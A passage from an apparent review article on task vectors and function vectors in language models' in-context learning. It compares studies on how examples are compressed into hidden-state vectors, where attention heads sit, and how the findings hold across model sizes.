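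In Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues inserted each kind of vector at the last token in layer 16 of 32 and averaged the accuracy over seven datasets, three of them from Todd and colleagues. The learned vector scored 83.5%, the extracted task vector 37.8% and the function vector 37.3%. Ordinary ICL with eight examples scored just under 80%. Extracted vectors work less well beyond a certain depth, so the middle layer puts them at some disadvantage, but the learned vector did better at every layer. When Yang and colleagues trained and inserted the learned vector at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, it scored 78.4%, while both extracted vectors scored below 3% there.

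Comparing this with ICL is not quite fair, however. For antonyms, ICL used eight examples in the prompt, while this method used 240 labelled words for training and another 160 to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues present the method as an efficient form of fine-tuning. On film-review sentiment, it scored 92.9%, compared with 91.6% for a minimal version of LoRA, a standard technique that trains small additions to the weights.

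A learned vector partly encodes the set of possible answers. Yang and colleagues trained one on SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false". When tested on the other six datasets, it scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar dataset with the labels "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the rest. Guessing between two labels would get about half of the RTE questions right, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels but not the ability to choose between them.

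Kwon and colleagues chose a different target. They argue that a vector should reproduce the probabilities that the model assigns under ICL, including when ICL is wrong. Their measure of the mismatch is

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{ICL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions over labels are identical and grows as they move apart. Among four existing methods, a smaller mismatch generally went with higher accuracy.

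To reduce the mismatch, they work at the last layer. For 256 unlabelled queries, they record the final hidden state without examples, $h_0(x)$, and with examples, $h_{\mathrm{ICL}}(x)$. They then use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to find a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference:

$$W h_0(x) \approx h_{\mathrm{ICL}}(x) - h_0(x)$$

For a new query, Kwon and colleagues add $W h_0(x)$ to the final state. The average score of this "Linear Task Vector" ranged from 71.2% to 79.6% across the five models, which recovered 61–85% of the improvement from examples. It beat the best existing method by 9.2 points in Llama 2 13B, the figure they quote in their abstract, but by only 3 to 8 points in the other four models. I2CL, an older method that inserts vectors at every layer, beat it on both Llama 2 models when they tuned I2CL as originally intended.

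The method also works between models. The 7B model reached 80.0% accuracy with a map derived from Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 73.6% with its own map. Because the two models' hidden states have different dimensions, Kwon and colleagues fitted the transferred map to scores over the shared vocabulary rather than to hidden states. The result therefore does not show that the models share an internal task vector.

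### How much one vector can hold

The Linear Task Vector uses a fixed matrix $W$ for each task, but the vector it adds is different for every query. Despite its name, it is therefore not evidence about a single vector. With a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA 7B, $W$ has nearly 17 million entries, whereas a task vector has 4,096.

Kwon and colleagues did test a fixed vector in the same position, namely the average of $h_{\mathrm{ICL}} - h_0$ over the 256 queries. In Llama 3.1 8B it scored 55.7%, compared with 75.2% for the linear map and 63.5% for no vector at all. They conclude that the vector has to depend on the query. At the last layer that is true almost by construction. Nothing remains above it but the matrix $W_{\mathrm{lm}}$ that turns the final state into scores for each token, so adding a constant $c$ gives

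$$W_{\mathrm{lm}}(h_0(x) + c) = W_{\mathrm{lm}}h_0(x) + W_{\mathrm{lm}}c$$

and every query gets the same bonus for "positive" and the same bonus for "negative". In a middle layer, the attention heads and perceptrons above can combine a fixed vector with the query, so its effect on the answer can vary. The failure of a constant at the top therefore says little about what a constant can do lower down.

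The learned vectors are more informative because each is one fixed vector for the whole task. In the same place in the same model, they raised accuracy from about 38% to 83%, so the low scores of extracted vectors there do not show the limit of what one vector can induce. Yang and colleagues tested on queries outside the training set, so the accuracy did not come just from answers stored in the vector. However, accuracy does not directly measure how much information a vector holds. Telling 18 tasks apart takes just over four bits, and the French words and capital cities come from the model's weights.

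Vectors learned by gradient descent don't show how much of a task the model itself compresses into one hidden state when it processes examples, because gradient descent can find a vector that the model would never produce from a prompt. The extracted vectors remain the relevant evidence. Their accuracy probably underestimates this compression, since a badly chosen layer or leftover information about the dummy query "plum" can cause a wrong answer even when the state contains the task.

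## How examples become a vector and how later layers use it

Attention heads carry information about the task from the examples to the last token. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's ten function-vector heads attend mainly to the example answers. In "good → bad, happy → sad, maximum →", they would attend mostly to "bad" and "sad". A head's output is a weighted mixture of information from the tokens it attends to, so the function vector could simply be a weighted sum of contributions from the examples.

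### The vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example that is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. They call this the linear combination conjecture and derive it from a toy model that learns linear regression. Each prompt contains vectors $x_i$ with answers $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model has to predict the answer for a new $x$. The matrix $W$ is the task and changes from prompt to prompt. The model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to one.

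Between each $x_i$ and $y_i$ the researchers placed an empty token to play the role of the arrow. They proved that training can settle on a solution in which an arrow position holds

$$z = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 X\beta \\ \alpha_2 Y\beta \end{pmatrix}$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the example inputs and answers, $\beta$ lists one weight per example, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. This has the form of an ordinary example with a blended input $X\beta$ and a blended answer $Y\beta$. If $z$ goes into a prompt with no examples, the model has only this blend to estimate the task from, and its estimate is proportional to

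$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

Such a matrix has rank one. For any query $q$, $W'q$ is the vector $Y\beta$ multiplied by a number, so all answers point along the same line. If language models worked exactly this way, a single task vector couldn't produce both Paris for France and Rome for Italy, which task vectors do easily. The toy model can't be a complete account of a language model, whose later layers can look up stored facts. Still, Dong and colleagues confirmed one consequence of the rank limit in Llama-7B. The task vector scored 55% on swapping upper and lower case in both directions, compared with 100% for ICL.

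Their results for Llama-13B allow a rougher check on whether the vector helps as much as one example. Zero-shot prompts with a task vector extracted from ten examples averaged 72.3% over five groups of tasks, while prompts with two ordinary examples and no vector averaged 72.9%. On linguistic tasks such as past tenses, the vector gave 85.2% and a single example only 56.2%. So the vector usually helps more than one example. This is compatible with the vector being a blend of ten examples, but it doesn't show that the model treats the vector as an example.

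The theory also does not explain why a model would form these blends. In the toy setting, they do not reduce the error and are useful only if training randomly deletes tokens, because they then serve as backup copies of the examples. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb language models in a similar way, but they did not test this.

### What each example contributes

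Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the contributions directly in Gemma 2 2B. They took the function vector from one prompt at a time instead of averaging over many. Then they blocked the last token's attention to everything except the query and example $i$, which gave a vector $v_i$ for that example alone. Finally, they fitted the full vector as

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

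with the same weights $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts. The mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. The sum also worked as a function vector. Inserted into zero-shot prompts, it recovered most of the accuracy of the original.

Although an attention head always computes a weighted sum, this result was not guaranteed, because the weights depend on the entire prompt and hiding the other examples could have changed them completely. The separate vectors could also resemble the full one only because they all contain the same heads' usual output. To check for this, Wang and colleagues fitted the full vectors with mismatched example vectors, and the fit was worse.

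In ordinary prompts, the weights depend mostly on position, with later examples getting more weight. Content matters when some examples are ambiguous. The pair "let → let" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, whereas "make → made" rules out copying. The researchers tested past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of which were unambiguous. When they prevented the examples from attending to one another, those three received 32% of the heads' attention to examples, which is about their share of the prompt. With normal attention between examples, they received 61%.

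Letting examples attend to one another could improve the vector by changing how much attention each example gets or by changing the contents that heads read from it. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues combined attention weights from runs with or without this interaction with contents from the other kind of run. Changing the weights usually helped more, and more consistently, than changing the contents, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

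They also tested whether the examples or the query steer this attention. For most of the ambiguous tasks, corrupting the examples' influence on the last token shifted attention towards the ambiguous examples, while corrupting the query's influence mainly reduced attention to all of them. This counts against the possibility that the model just finds the example most similar to the query and adapts its answer. But the query mattered more for ambiguous capitalisation prompts and for ordinary country-to-capital prompts.

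### A small subspace for the task, or for the answer

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how much of the hidden state the task occupies. Their theory again uses linear regression, with each answer equal to $\langle w, x\rangle$ and every task of the form

$$w = U\beta$$

where $U$ is a fixed matrix with $r$ columns and $r$ is much smaller than the number of input dimensions $d$. Tasks differ only in the $r$ numbers in $\beta$, so the main error in estimating a task depends on $r$ rather than $d$. If a language model works in a similar way, a small part of its hidden state should be enough to carry the task.

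To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B 12-example prompts for 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. At layer 30, they identified the directions in the hidden state that varied most closely with the target outputs. At most 73 of the 4,096 dimensions accounted for 98% of this relationship. They then ran each query with good examples and with corrupted ones, and copied only those 73 dimensions from the good run into the corrupted run. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap to the 66.0% reached with good examples. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

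Much of this could be information about the answer rather than the task. Both runs had the same query, so by layer 30 of 32 the good run had probably already computed "Paris", and copying its state could transfer that word directly. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to avoid this problem. The layer results also suggest this, because copying the whole state had almost no effect up to layer 14 and a large one only after layer 21, whereas task vectors work best around the middle of a model. Labels for 34 relations could also produce at most 34 dimensions, so the 73 dimensions must partly reflect differences between answers within a relation.

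In control experiments, Tang and colleagues copied the subspace from a run on a different relation. The model then gave that relation's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of equal size. This rules out an effect of size alone, but copying a finished answer would give the same result. The experiment therefore shows that a small part of a late hidden state largely determines the prediction, but not that the model compresses the task into 73 dimensions.

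### Tasks the model can tell apart

A vector can work only if the hidden state distinguishes its task from others. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) describe ICL as encoding, where the earlier layers identify the task, followed by decoding, where the later layers run a procedure suited to it. They measure the encoding with task decodability. For each hidden state just before the answer, they find the ten most similar states from other prompts and predict its task by majority vote. Task decodability is the share of correct predictions at the layer where this share is highest.

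The tasks had to have similar inputs so that the model could not identify the task from the input words alone. In one set, the model had to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, and in another it had to apply logical operations such as AND and XOR to five-digit binary numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, states for AND, OR and nouns formed clear clusters, but those for XOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with states from prompts that had no consistent task. Inserting a task's average state improved accuracy by up to about 14% for the well-separated tasks but by only about 2% for the overlapping ones. Tasks with higher decodability also tended to have higher ICL accuracy.

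Hard tasks might be difficult both to identify and to carry out, which would produce the same correlation. Han and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments help test this explanation because they change the two stages separately. They also prompted the model with a stronger signal about the task.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy | Decodability, binary operations | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
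| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Stronger prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers improved both decodability and accuracy by a large margin. Fine-tuning the last ten layers could not change decodability, because the researchers measured it at an earlier layer, but it still raised accuracy on binary operations by 40 points. The stronger prompt made parts of speech almost perfectly decodable, yet accuracy reached only 34.4%. A model can therefore identify a task and still perform it badly. Inserting a vector can help the model identify the task, but it can't supply a procedure that the later layers lack.

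### When vectors emerge in small transformers

Han and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to see when the two stages develop. Each input was a list of 16 numbers in four groups of four, and only one group affected the answer. A model that identifies that group needs about four examples to solve the regression, while one that doesn't may need 16.

Early in training, the hidden states for the four groups overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a regression on all 16 numbers. The states for one group separated first, and the error on that group fell sharply at about epoch 10. The other three groups separated later, and their error fell again at about epoch 40. Between these two drops, replacing a state with the average for a group in the other cluster greatly increased the error, while swaps among the three groups that still shared a cluster barely changed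 it. So at that stage the model had only two procedures, one for each cluster.

In-context learning doesn't always require separate representations for different tasks. When Han and colleagues trained a transformer on several families of regression problems, it learned three of them well even though its states for those three overlapped. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that the three families relied on many of the same heads, so the model probably used a single procedure for all of them.

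In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested insertion itself in an even smaller model, with three layers and four heads per layer. After training on linear functions of six numbers, the model had a mean squared error of about 0.25 with an inserted vector and no examples, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The vector usually came from the second layer. Inserting it was less accurate than ordinary ICL, and the vector appeared only with one prompt format, which had a placeholder at the beginning and nothing between each input and its answer.

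Yang, Lin and colleagues found no sign of a task vector when they put an arrow-like token between each input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Dong and colleagues' theory, however, places the blended examples at exactly those tokens. The two toy models differ in their attention and in how they represent position, so one result doesn't refute the other, and neither can be assumed to hold for language models in general. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can use the meaning an arrow has in ordinary text, whereas the token in their training data was only a spacer.

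The vectors also became less distinct as the researchers added layers. In an eight-layer model, insertion did little better than chance unless they added a term to the training loss that rewarded accurate predictions from an inserted vector. With that term, the vector nearly matched ICL, provided it was not in the first layers. Deeper toy models seem to spread the task over several layers. That trend doesn't continue to large language models, since Llama 2 70B has an effective function vector despite its 80 layers.

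Han and colleagues also studied ordinary pretraining, using saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model. They found that decodability and ICL accuracy again rose together, but gradually, without the sudden drops in error seen in the small transformer.

### From the vector to the answer

A function vector loses most of its effect when researchers add it in late layers. If it directly favoured the right answers, it should work as well there as in earlier layers, because few layers remain to interfere with it. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in the later layers, which must still combine the task with the query to find the answer.

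Todd and colleagues projected GPT-J's function vectors onto the vocabulary, as Hendel and colleagues did with task vectors, and again the highest-ranked words were often possible answers to the task. To test whether a function vector works just by making a certain class of words more likely, they built a second vector to match the original on its top 100 words. On zero-shot antonym prompts, the second vector scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original, so the top-ranked words explain little of the antonym vector's effect.

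Another simple possibility comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Some relations between words correspond roughly to a fixed offset, so that adding the difference between "Paris" and "France" to "Italy" gives a point near "Rome". Todd and colleagues point out that this cannot work for tasks that lead back to the starting word. An offset $v$ for antonyms would have to satisfy

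$$\text{hot} + v = \text{cold}, \qquad \text{cold} + v = \text{hot}$$

Adding the equations gives $2v = 0$, so the offset would do nothing. Days of the week have the same problem. If adding $v$ moves each day to the next, adding it seven times to Monday gives Monday again, so $7v = 0$.

A fixed offset fails even if answers only need to be approximate. To bring "hot" closer to "cold" than to itself, $v$ must point from "hot" towards "cold", but the same $v$ then pushes "cold" further away from "hot". One antonym vector nevertheless works for queries in both directions, so the later layers must respond to it differently depending on the query.

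### Features inside the vector

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) looked for recognisable parts of task vectors in Gemma 1 2B. The researchers computed the task vectors by averaging the hidden states of arrow tokens at layer 12 of 18. To break them into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

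Applying the autoencoder directly gave more than ten features per vector, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector worked less well. One reason is that an average over many prompts looks unlike the individual states the autoencoder learned from. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

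where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ falls as the inserted vector makes correct answers more probable, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights and pushes unneeded ones to zero. This removed about 70% of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect.

In ordinary text, many of the remaining features fire just before a task is completed. An antonym feature, for instance, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In ICL prompts, about 90% of the total activation of these task-execution features falls on arrow tokens. Most of these features improve only one task when inserted alone. Translation into English is an exception, because several source languages share a general translation feature and need another feature to specify the language.

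The execution features are active in ordinary text and are linked to another group, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-detection features. Both findings make it less likely that optimisation selected features that work when inserted but that the model doesn't normally use. Task-detection features are active once a task has been completed, with about 97% of their activation on the example answers. When the researchers removed them and held the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features became much weaker for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and turning verbs into gerunds.

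This shows more concretely how the vector forms. Features at "bad" and "sad" detect that an antonym has just appeared, and attention heads and perceptrons carry this information to the final arrow, where execution features prepare the model to produce another antonym. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that the heads read mainly from example answers. The picture is incomplete, though, because the researchers searched only the upper layers, from layer 10 onwards, and circuits with 500 components preserved about 60% of the model's task performance on average.

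### Which findings cover several model sizes

The studies differ a good deal in how many sizes they covered.

| Finding | Main model | Other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors lose their effect in late layers | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX 20B; Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B |
| The vector is close to a weighted sum over examples | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B and 27B; Llama 3.2 1B and 3B; Llama 3.1 8B |
| Decodability rises with ICL accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B; Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B |
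| A few sparse features preserve the vector's effect | Gemma 1 2B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| A small subspace restores most of the accuracy | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |

The subspace result comes from two models of nearly the same size, so it provides little evidence about the effect of scale. Dong and colleagues used Llama-7B and Llama-13B for different tests. The vocabulary reconstruction figures are for GPT-J, and the analysis linking detection to execution features centred on Gemma 1 2B.

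A pattern that recurs across models may still vary in strength. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.925 applies to Gemma 2 2B, and Han and colleagues' insertion gains of 14% and 2% come from Llama 3.1 8B. In all five of Han and colleagues' models, the same tasks had the clearest representations: nouns, pronouns and verbs among the parts of speech, and AND, NAND, OR and NOR among the binary operations. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from similar text.

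## Where the heads sit and how many are needed

The heads that supply a function vector are in some layers, adding the vector works best at others, and adding it above a certain depth has almost no effect. Researchers tend to call all of these places "the middle layers", which makes them easy to confuse. The table lists them for the five models that Todd and colleagues studied, with relative depths in brackets.

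| Model | Layers | Heads with the highest AIE | Usual insertion layer | Where insertion stops working |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | early-middle layers | 9 (0.321) | about two-thirds of the way up |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | layers 10–20 (0.23–0.45) | 15 (0.341) | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | middle layers | 11 (0.344) | about two-thirds of the way up |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | middle layers | 14 (0.350) | around layers 20–25 (0.50–0.63) |
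| Llama 2 70B | 80 | middle layers | 26 (0.325) | after layer 48 (0.60) |

### The insertion layer and the cut-off

The usual insertion layers all have a relative depth between 0.32 and 0.35, but this is a convention that Todd and colleagues chose for every model, not a result. Yin and Steinhardt applied it to models as small as Pythia 70M, where a third of the way up is layer 2 of 6. Moving by one layer in that model changes the relative depth by 0.17, so its relative depths can't be compared precisely with those in Llama 2 70B.

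To find the best layer for insertion, Todd and colleagues also added the vectors at each layer in turn. In all three sizes of Llama 2, accuracy was generally highest in the early to middle layers, however many layers the model had. But on GPT-J tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as picking the one fruit from a list of animals, accuracy changed little from layer to layer, so these tasks have no clear best layer to compare across models. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* also reports the highest zero-shot accuracy at intermediate layers in models that take images.

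The cut-off is easier to locate because accuracy falls sharply there, most sharply in the largest models. The drop comes around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. On two other tasks, naming the next item and naming the previous item in a series such as the days of the week, the drop came about two-thirds of the way through the layers in GPT-J and all three sizes of Llama 2.

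Insertion begins to fail at roughly the same fraction of the depth across models. At that point, Llama 2 13B still has 15 to 20 layers left, while Llama 2 70B has 32, as many as Llama 2 7B has in total. This makes it unlikely that a model simply needs a fixed number of layers after the insertion to apply the task to the query. Todd and colleagues give only approximate layers, so the spread in that fraction, from 0.50 to 0.67, may not reflect real differences between models.

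### Heads above the cut-off

The heads cover a wider range of layers. Most of GPT-J's ten are in the early-middle layers, but one is in layer 24, at a relative depth of 0.86. When GPT-J processes ordinary examples, the sum of the ten outputs is therefore complete only after layer 24, but adding that sum to a zero-shot prompt stops working by about layer 19. So the complete function vector never exists in an ordinary run at a depth where the model could use it. Researchers construct it by adding outputs that the heads produce at different layers. The head in layer 24 presumably affects the answer more directly than the others, because only a few layers remain above it.

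If depth matters this much, a head's output might work best at the layer where the head normally produces it. Adler and colleagues gained 13 points by adding each output at its own layer, which supports this idea. But in Todd and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, this method did no better overall than adding a single summed vector. It also has no single insertion layer to vary, so it cannot be used to find a cut-off.

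### GPT-NeoX and the choice of measure

The strongest heads in GPT-NeoX cluster in layers 10 to 20 of 44, while those in the other four models lie closer to the middle. Size does not explain the difference, since both the smaller Llama 2 13B and the larger Llama 2 70B follow the usual pattern. The number of heads per layer does not explain it either, since GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B both have 64. GPT-NeoX was also trained on about as much text as GPT-J, 472 billion tokens compared with 402 billion.

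The cause could still be the architecture, which GPT-NeoX shares with the Pythia models. But Yin and Steinhardt describe Pythia's FV heads as slightly deeper than the early-middle layers, which doesn't suggest an unusually early position. Their description is too general to be conclusive. Whatever the cause, GPT-NeoX responds to a vector inserted at layer 15 about as well as GPT-J does at layer 9, so the position of the heads does not determine the layer where insertion works.

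Where the heads appear to sit also depends on how researchers select them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found heads that support the right answer as late as the last three layers of Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, which have 24 layers each. That study measured only a head's direct contribution to the output, which favours late heads. The AIE also includes a head's effect through later layers. A difference in head location between two models therefore means little unless researchers used the same measure to select the heads in both.

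### The same layer number or the same relative depth?

Hendel and colleagues save the task vector and insert it at the same layer, so they have only one location to find. They tested different layers in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B and measured accuracy for each. All three models performed best at a similar intermediate layer, despite their different depths. Accuracy followed a similar pattern across layers in GPT-J and three Pythia models.

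"A similar layer" is ambiguous, though, because it could mean a similar layer number or a similar relative depth. The three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. If, for illustration, the best layer were number 15 in each, its relative depth would be 0.47, 0.38 and 0.25, which is closer to the bottom of the stack in larger models. If the relative depth were constant instead, the best layer's number would almost double from the smallest model to the largest.

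Hendel and colleagues' wording suggests that the peak falls at the same layer number across model sizes, but they don't list the best layers. Their Pythia models provide little evidence on this because they have 32 or 36 layers, which is too similar to separate a fixed layer number from a constant relative depth. The results support an intermediate peak at every size they tested, but do not establish that its relative depth is constant. For function vectors, the cut-offs in Llama 2 13B and 70B are better evidence that relative depth is the right scale.

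### How many heads go into the vector

Todd and colleagues say that a small set of heads carries the task. Their choices and the highest AIE values they report are as follows.

| Model | All heads | Heads in the vector | Share of all heads | Highest AIE of any head |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | 0.053 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.047 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | – |
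| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.037 |

The share is about 2% to 3% in every model because Todd and colleagues chose it. They based the number on an experiment in GPT-J alone, where they built vectors from different numbers of heads and tested them on 18 tasks. For most tasks, the improvement began to level off at around ten heads, though some tasks continued to benefit from more. The vectors also work in the larger models, so the chosen heads are enough to induce many tasks there, but a much smaller set might have been enough in Llama 2 70B.

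Yin and Steinhardt also selected a fixed share of heads, the top 2%. That is one of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M, two or three heads in Pythia 1B, and about 20 in Pythia 6.9B. Any average over "the FV heads" of Pythia 70M is therefore the score of one head, which makes it much more sensitive to chance than the same average in a larger model.

Researchers have used quite different numbers of heads for the same model. In Llama 2 7B, Todd and colleagues used 20, Kwon and colleagues used 10, and Yang and colleagues, in their study of learned task vectors, used 100, or nearly 10% of the model's heads. Yang and colleagues also used 100 heads for Llama 2 13B, about 6% of its total, and for three Llama 3 models. The researchers chose these numbers as settings for their methods, so the numbers don't show how many heads a model needs.

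To turn the share into a finding, researchers would have to fix the result they want and let the number of heads vary. One could define the required number as

$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \mathrm{acc}(k) \geq 0.9 \max_{k'} \mathrm{acc}(k')\right\}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(k)$ is the accuracy with a vector built from the top $k$ heads. This is the smallest number of heads that gives 90% of the best accuracy any number gives. If $k^*$ stayed near ten from Llama 2 7B to 70B, the model would need a constant number of heads. If $k^*$ divided by the total number of heads stayed the same, it would need a constant share.

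In such a test, the experimenters should rank the heads on different tasks from those they use to measure accuracy. They should also adjust the strength of the vector separately for each $k$, because adding more outputs usually makes the vector longer, and a longer vector may work better for that reason alone.

### Studies that let the number vary

*Causality ≠ Invariance* varied the number of heads and the strength of its vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, then reported the best setting for each model. It did this to compare function vectors with vectors built from heads that represent a concept stably across formats, not to find the smallest sufficient set of heads. It also found that most heads have an AIE near zero, with a long tail of a few higher scores. This finding is the best support for "a small set of heads" in large models because it doesn't depend on a preset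 share of heads. But the long tail has no obvious cutoff, so the finding doesn't show how many heads are needed.

Comparing a fixed number of heads across model sizes can make two rankings look more distinct in the larger model. The same paper compared the 100 highest-scoring heads by AIE with the 100 highest-scoring by stability. The lists shared 28 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and only 6 in Llama 3.1 70B. However, 100 heads are about 10% of the 1,024 heads in the 8B model and 2% of the 5,120 in the 70B model, so two random lists of that length would share about ten heads in the first and two in the second. The observed overlap is roughly three times chance in both models.

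*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* came closer to counting the heads. The model had to infer a rule about two numbers from examples, such as whether their sum exceeds 7, and answer A or B. The paper kept only heads whose effect was statistically significant and at least 5% as large as the effect of switching the rule in the examples.

| Model | All heads | Selected heads, two types of rule | Share of all heads |
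|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 14 and 11 | 3.6% and 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 13 and 14 | 10.2% and 10.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 14 and 15 | 3.6% and 3.9% |

The number of heads hardly changes, but the share in Pythia 1B is about three times as high as in the other two models. This pattern comes partly from the method, because an earlier screening step left only 20 to 30 candidates in each model, whatever its total. The three models also cover only a small range of sizes. The result is a reason to doubt the 2% rule, but it doesn't establish that the number of heads stays constant across model sizes.

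About a third of the selected heads in that study suppressed the right answer, so a function vector built from the heads with the highest AIE scores would probably exclude them.

Even a correct count is of little use unless we also know which heads to include. Adler and colleagues tried ranking heads by the size of their average output, without subtracting the usual output. This ranking agreed with their normal one on five or six heads out of ten, but the vectors it produced scored zero on capital cities at every strength they tried. The replacement heads had large outputs for reasons unrelated to the task. Todd and colleagues calculated the heads' effects separately for each task and found that, at least in GPT-J, the important heads are fairly consistent across tasks.

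### The strongest single head

The highest AIE falls from 0.053 in GPT-J to 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues call this a slight drop and point out that the number of heads rises at the same time. Within Llama 2, the maximum falls by about a fifth while the number of heads increases fivefold. The trend is weak because it rests on only three values from two model families.

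Some of the decline may come from the measure, because the AIE has less room to rise in a model that already does well on shuffled-label prompts. Llama 2 70B gets 52.3% of these prompts right, against 39.1% for GPT-J. Dividing each model's maximum AIE by the share of prompts it still gets wrong gives 0.087 for GPT-J and 0.078 for Llama 2 70B, which reduces the gap between them from 30% to about 11%. This correction is rough because it combines probabilities with accuracies, and the accuracies come from only six tasks.

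The averages may also cover different tasks for different models, because Todd and colleagues left out the tasks each model did badly on. A stronger model's average probably includes more of the difficult tasks, where any one head could have a smaller effect.

For comparisons between models, it would be better to express a head's effect as a fraction of the whole effect of good examples. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* does something similar with

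$$d_h = \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{R_h - R_{\mathrm{corr}}}{R_{\mathrm{clean}} - R_{\mathrm{corr}}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels. $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$ comes from a prompt that shows the right rule, $R_{\mathrm{corr}}$ from one that shows another rule, and $R_h$ from a run in which the experimenter intervenes on head $h$ alone. A value of 0.1 then means a tenth of the full effect in any model.

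### Scores from 70 million to 7 billion parameters

Yin and Steinhardt calculated the same score, which they call the FV score, in 12 smaller models. They looked at the strongest head, the average of the top 2% of heads and the average of all heads, and found no clear trend with model size. Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B had much higher maximum scores than the other models, while the scores in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B were very low.

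Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 70M may be too small for FV heads to emerge. Size can't be the reason in Llama 2 7B, one of the two largest models they studied. It has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia 6.9B, and its heads have the same width, so the model family clearly matters more than size in this comparison. The difference between these two models must come from something else, such as the training data or other details of the architecture. Yin and Steinhardt mention architecture but did not test it.

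The low scores that Yin and Steinhardt found in Llama 2 7B don't necessarily conflict with the maximum of 0.047 that Todd and colleagues measured, which is close to GPT-J's. Todd and colleagues did not test any Pythia model, and Yin and Steinhardt did not test GPT-J, so GPT-J might also score low compared with Pythia 1B. The tasks also differed, since Yin and Steinhardt included tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues left these out when they calculated the AIE.

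### Head width as a possible explanation

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B score high because their heads are wide for the size of the model, which produces stronger function vectors. The heads have 256 dimensions in Pythia 1B and 128 in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size. As further evidence, Yin and Steinhardt cite Pythia 2.8B, whose heads have only 80 dimensions. It was the only model in which adding the function vector failed to recover most of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels.

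Yin and Steinhardt call this evidence preliminary, and it has gaps. The idea works only for comparisons between models of similar size. Pythia 70M has very wide heads for its parameter count, but its scores are among the lowest. GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, has 64-dimensional heads, even narrower than those of Pythia 2.8B, but they do not list it as a failure.

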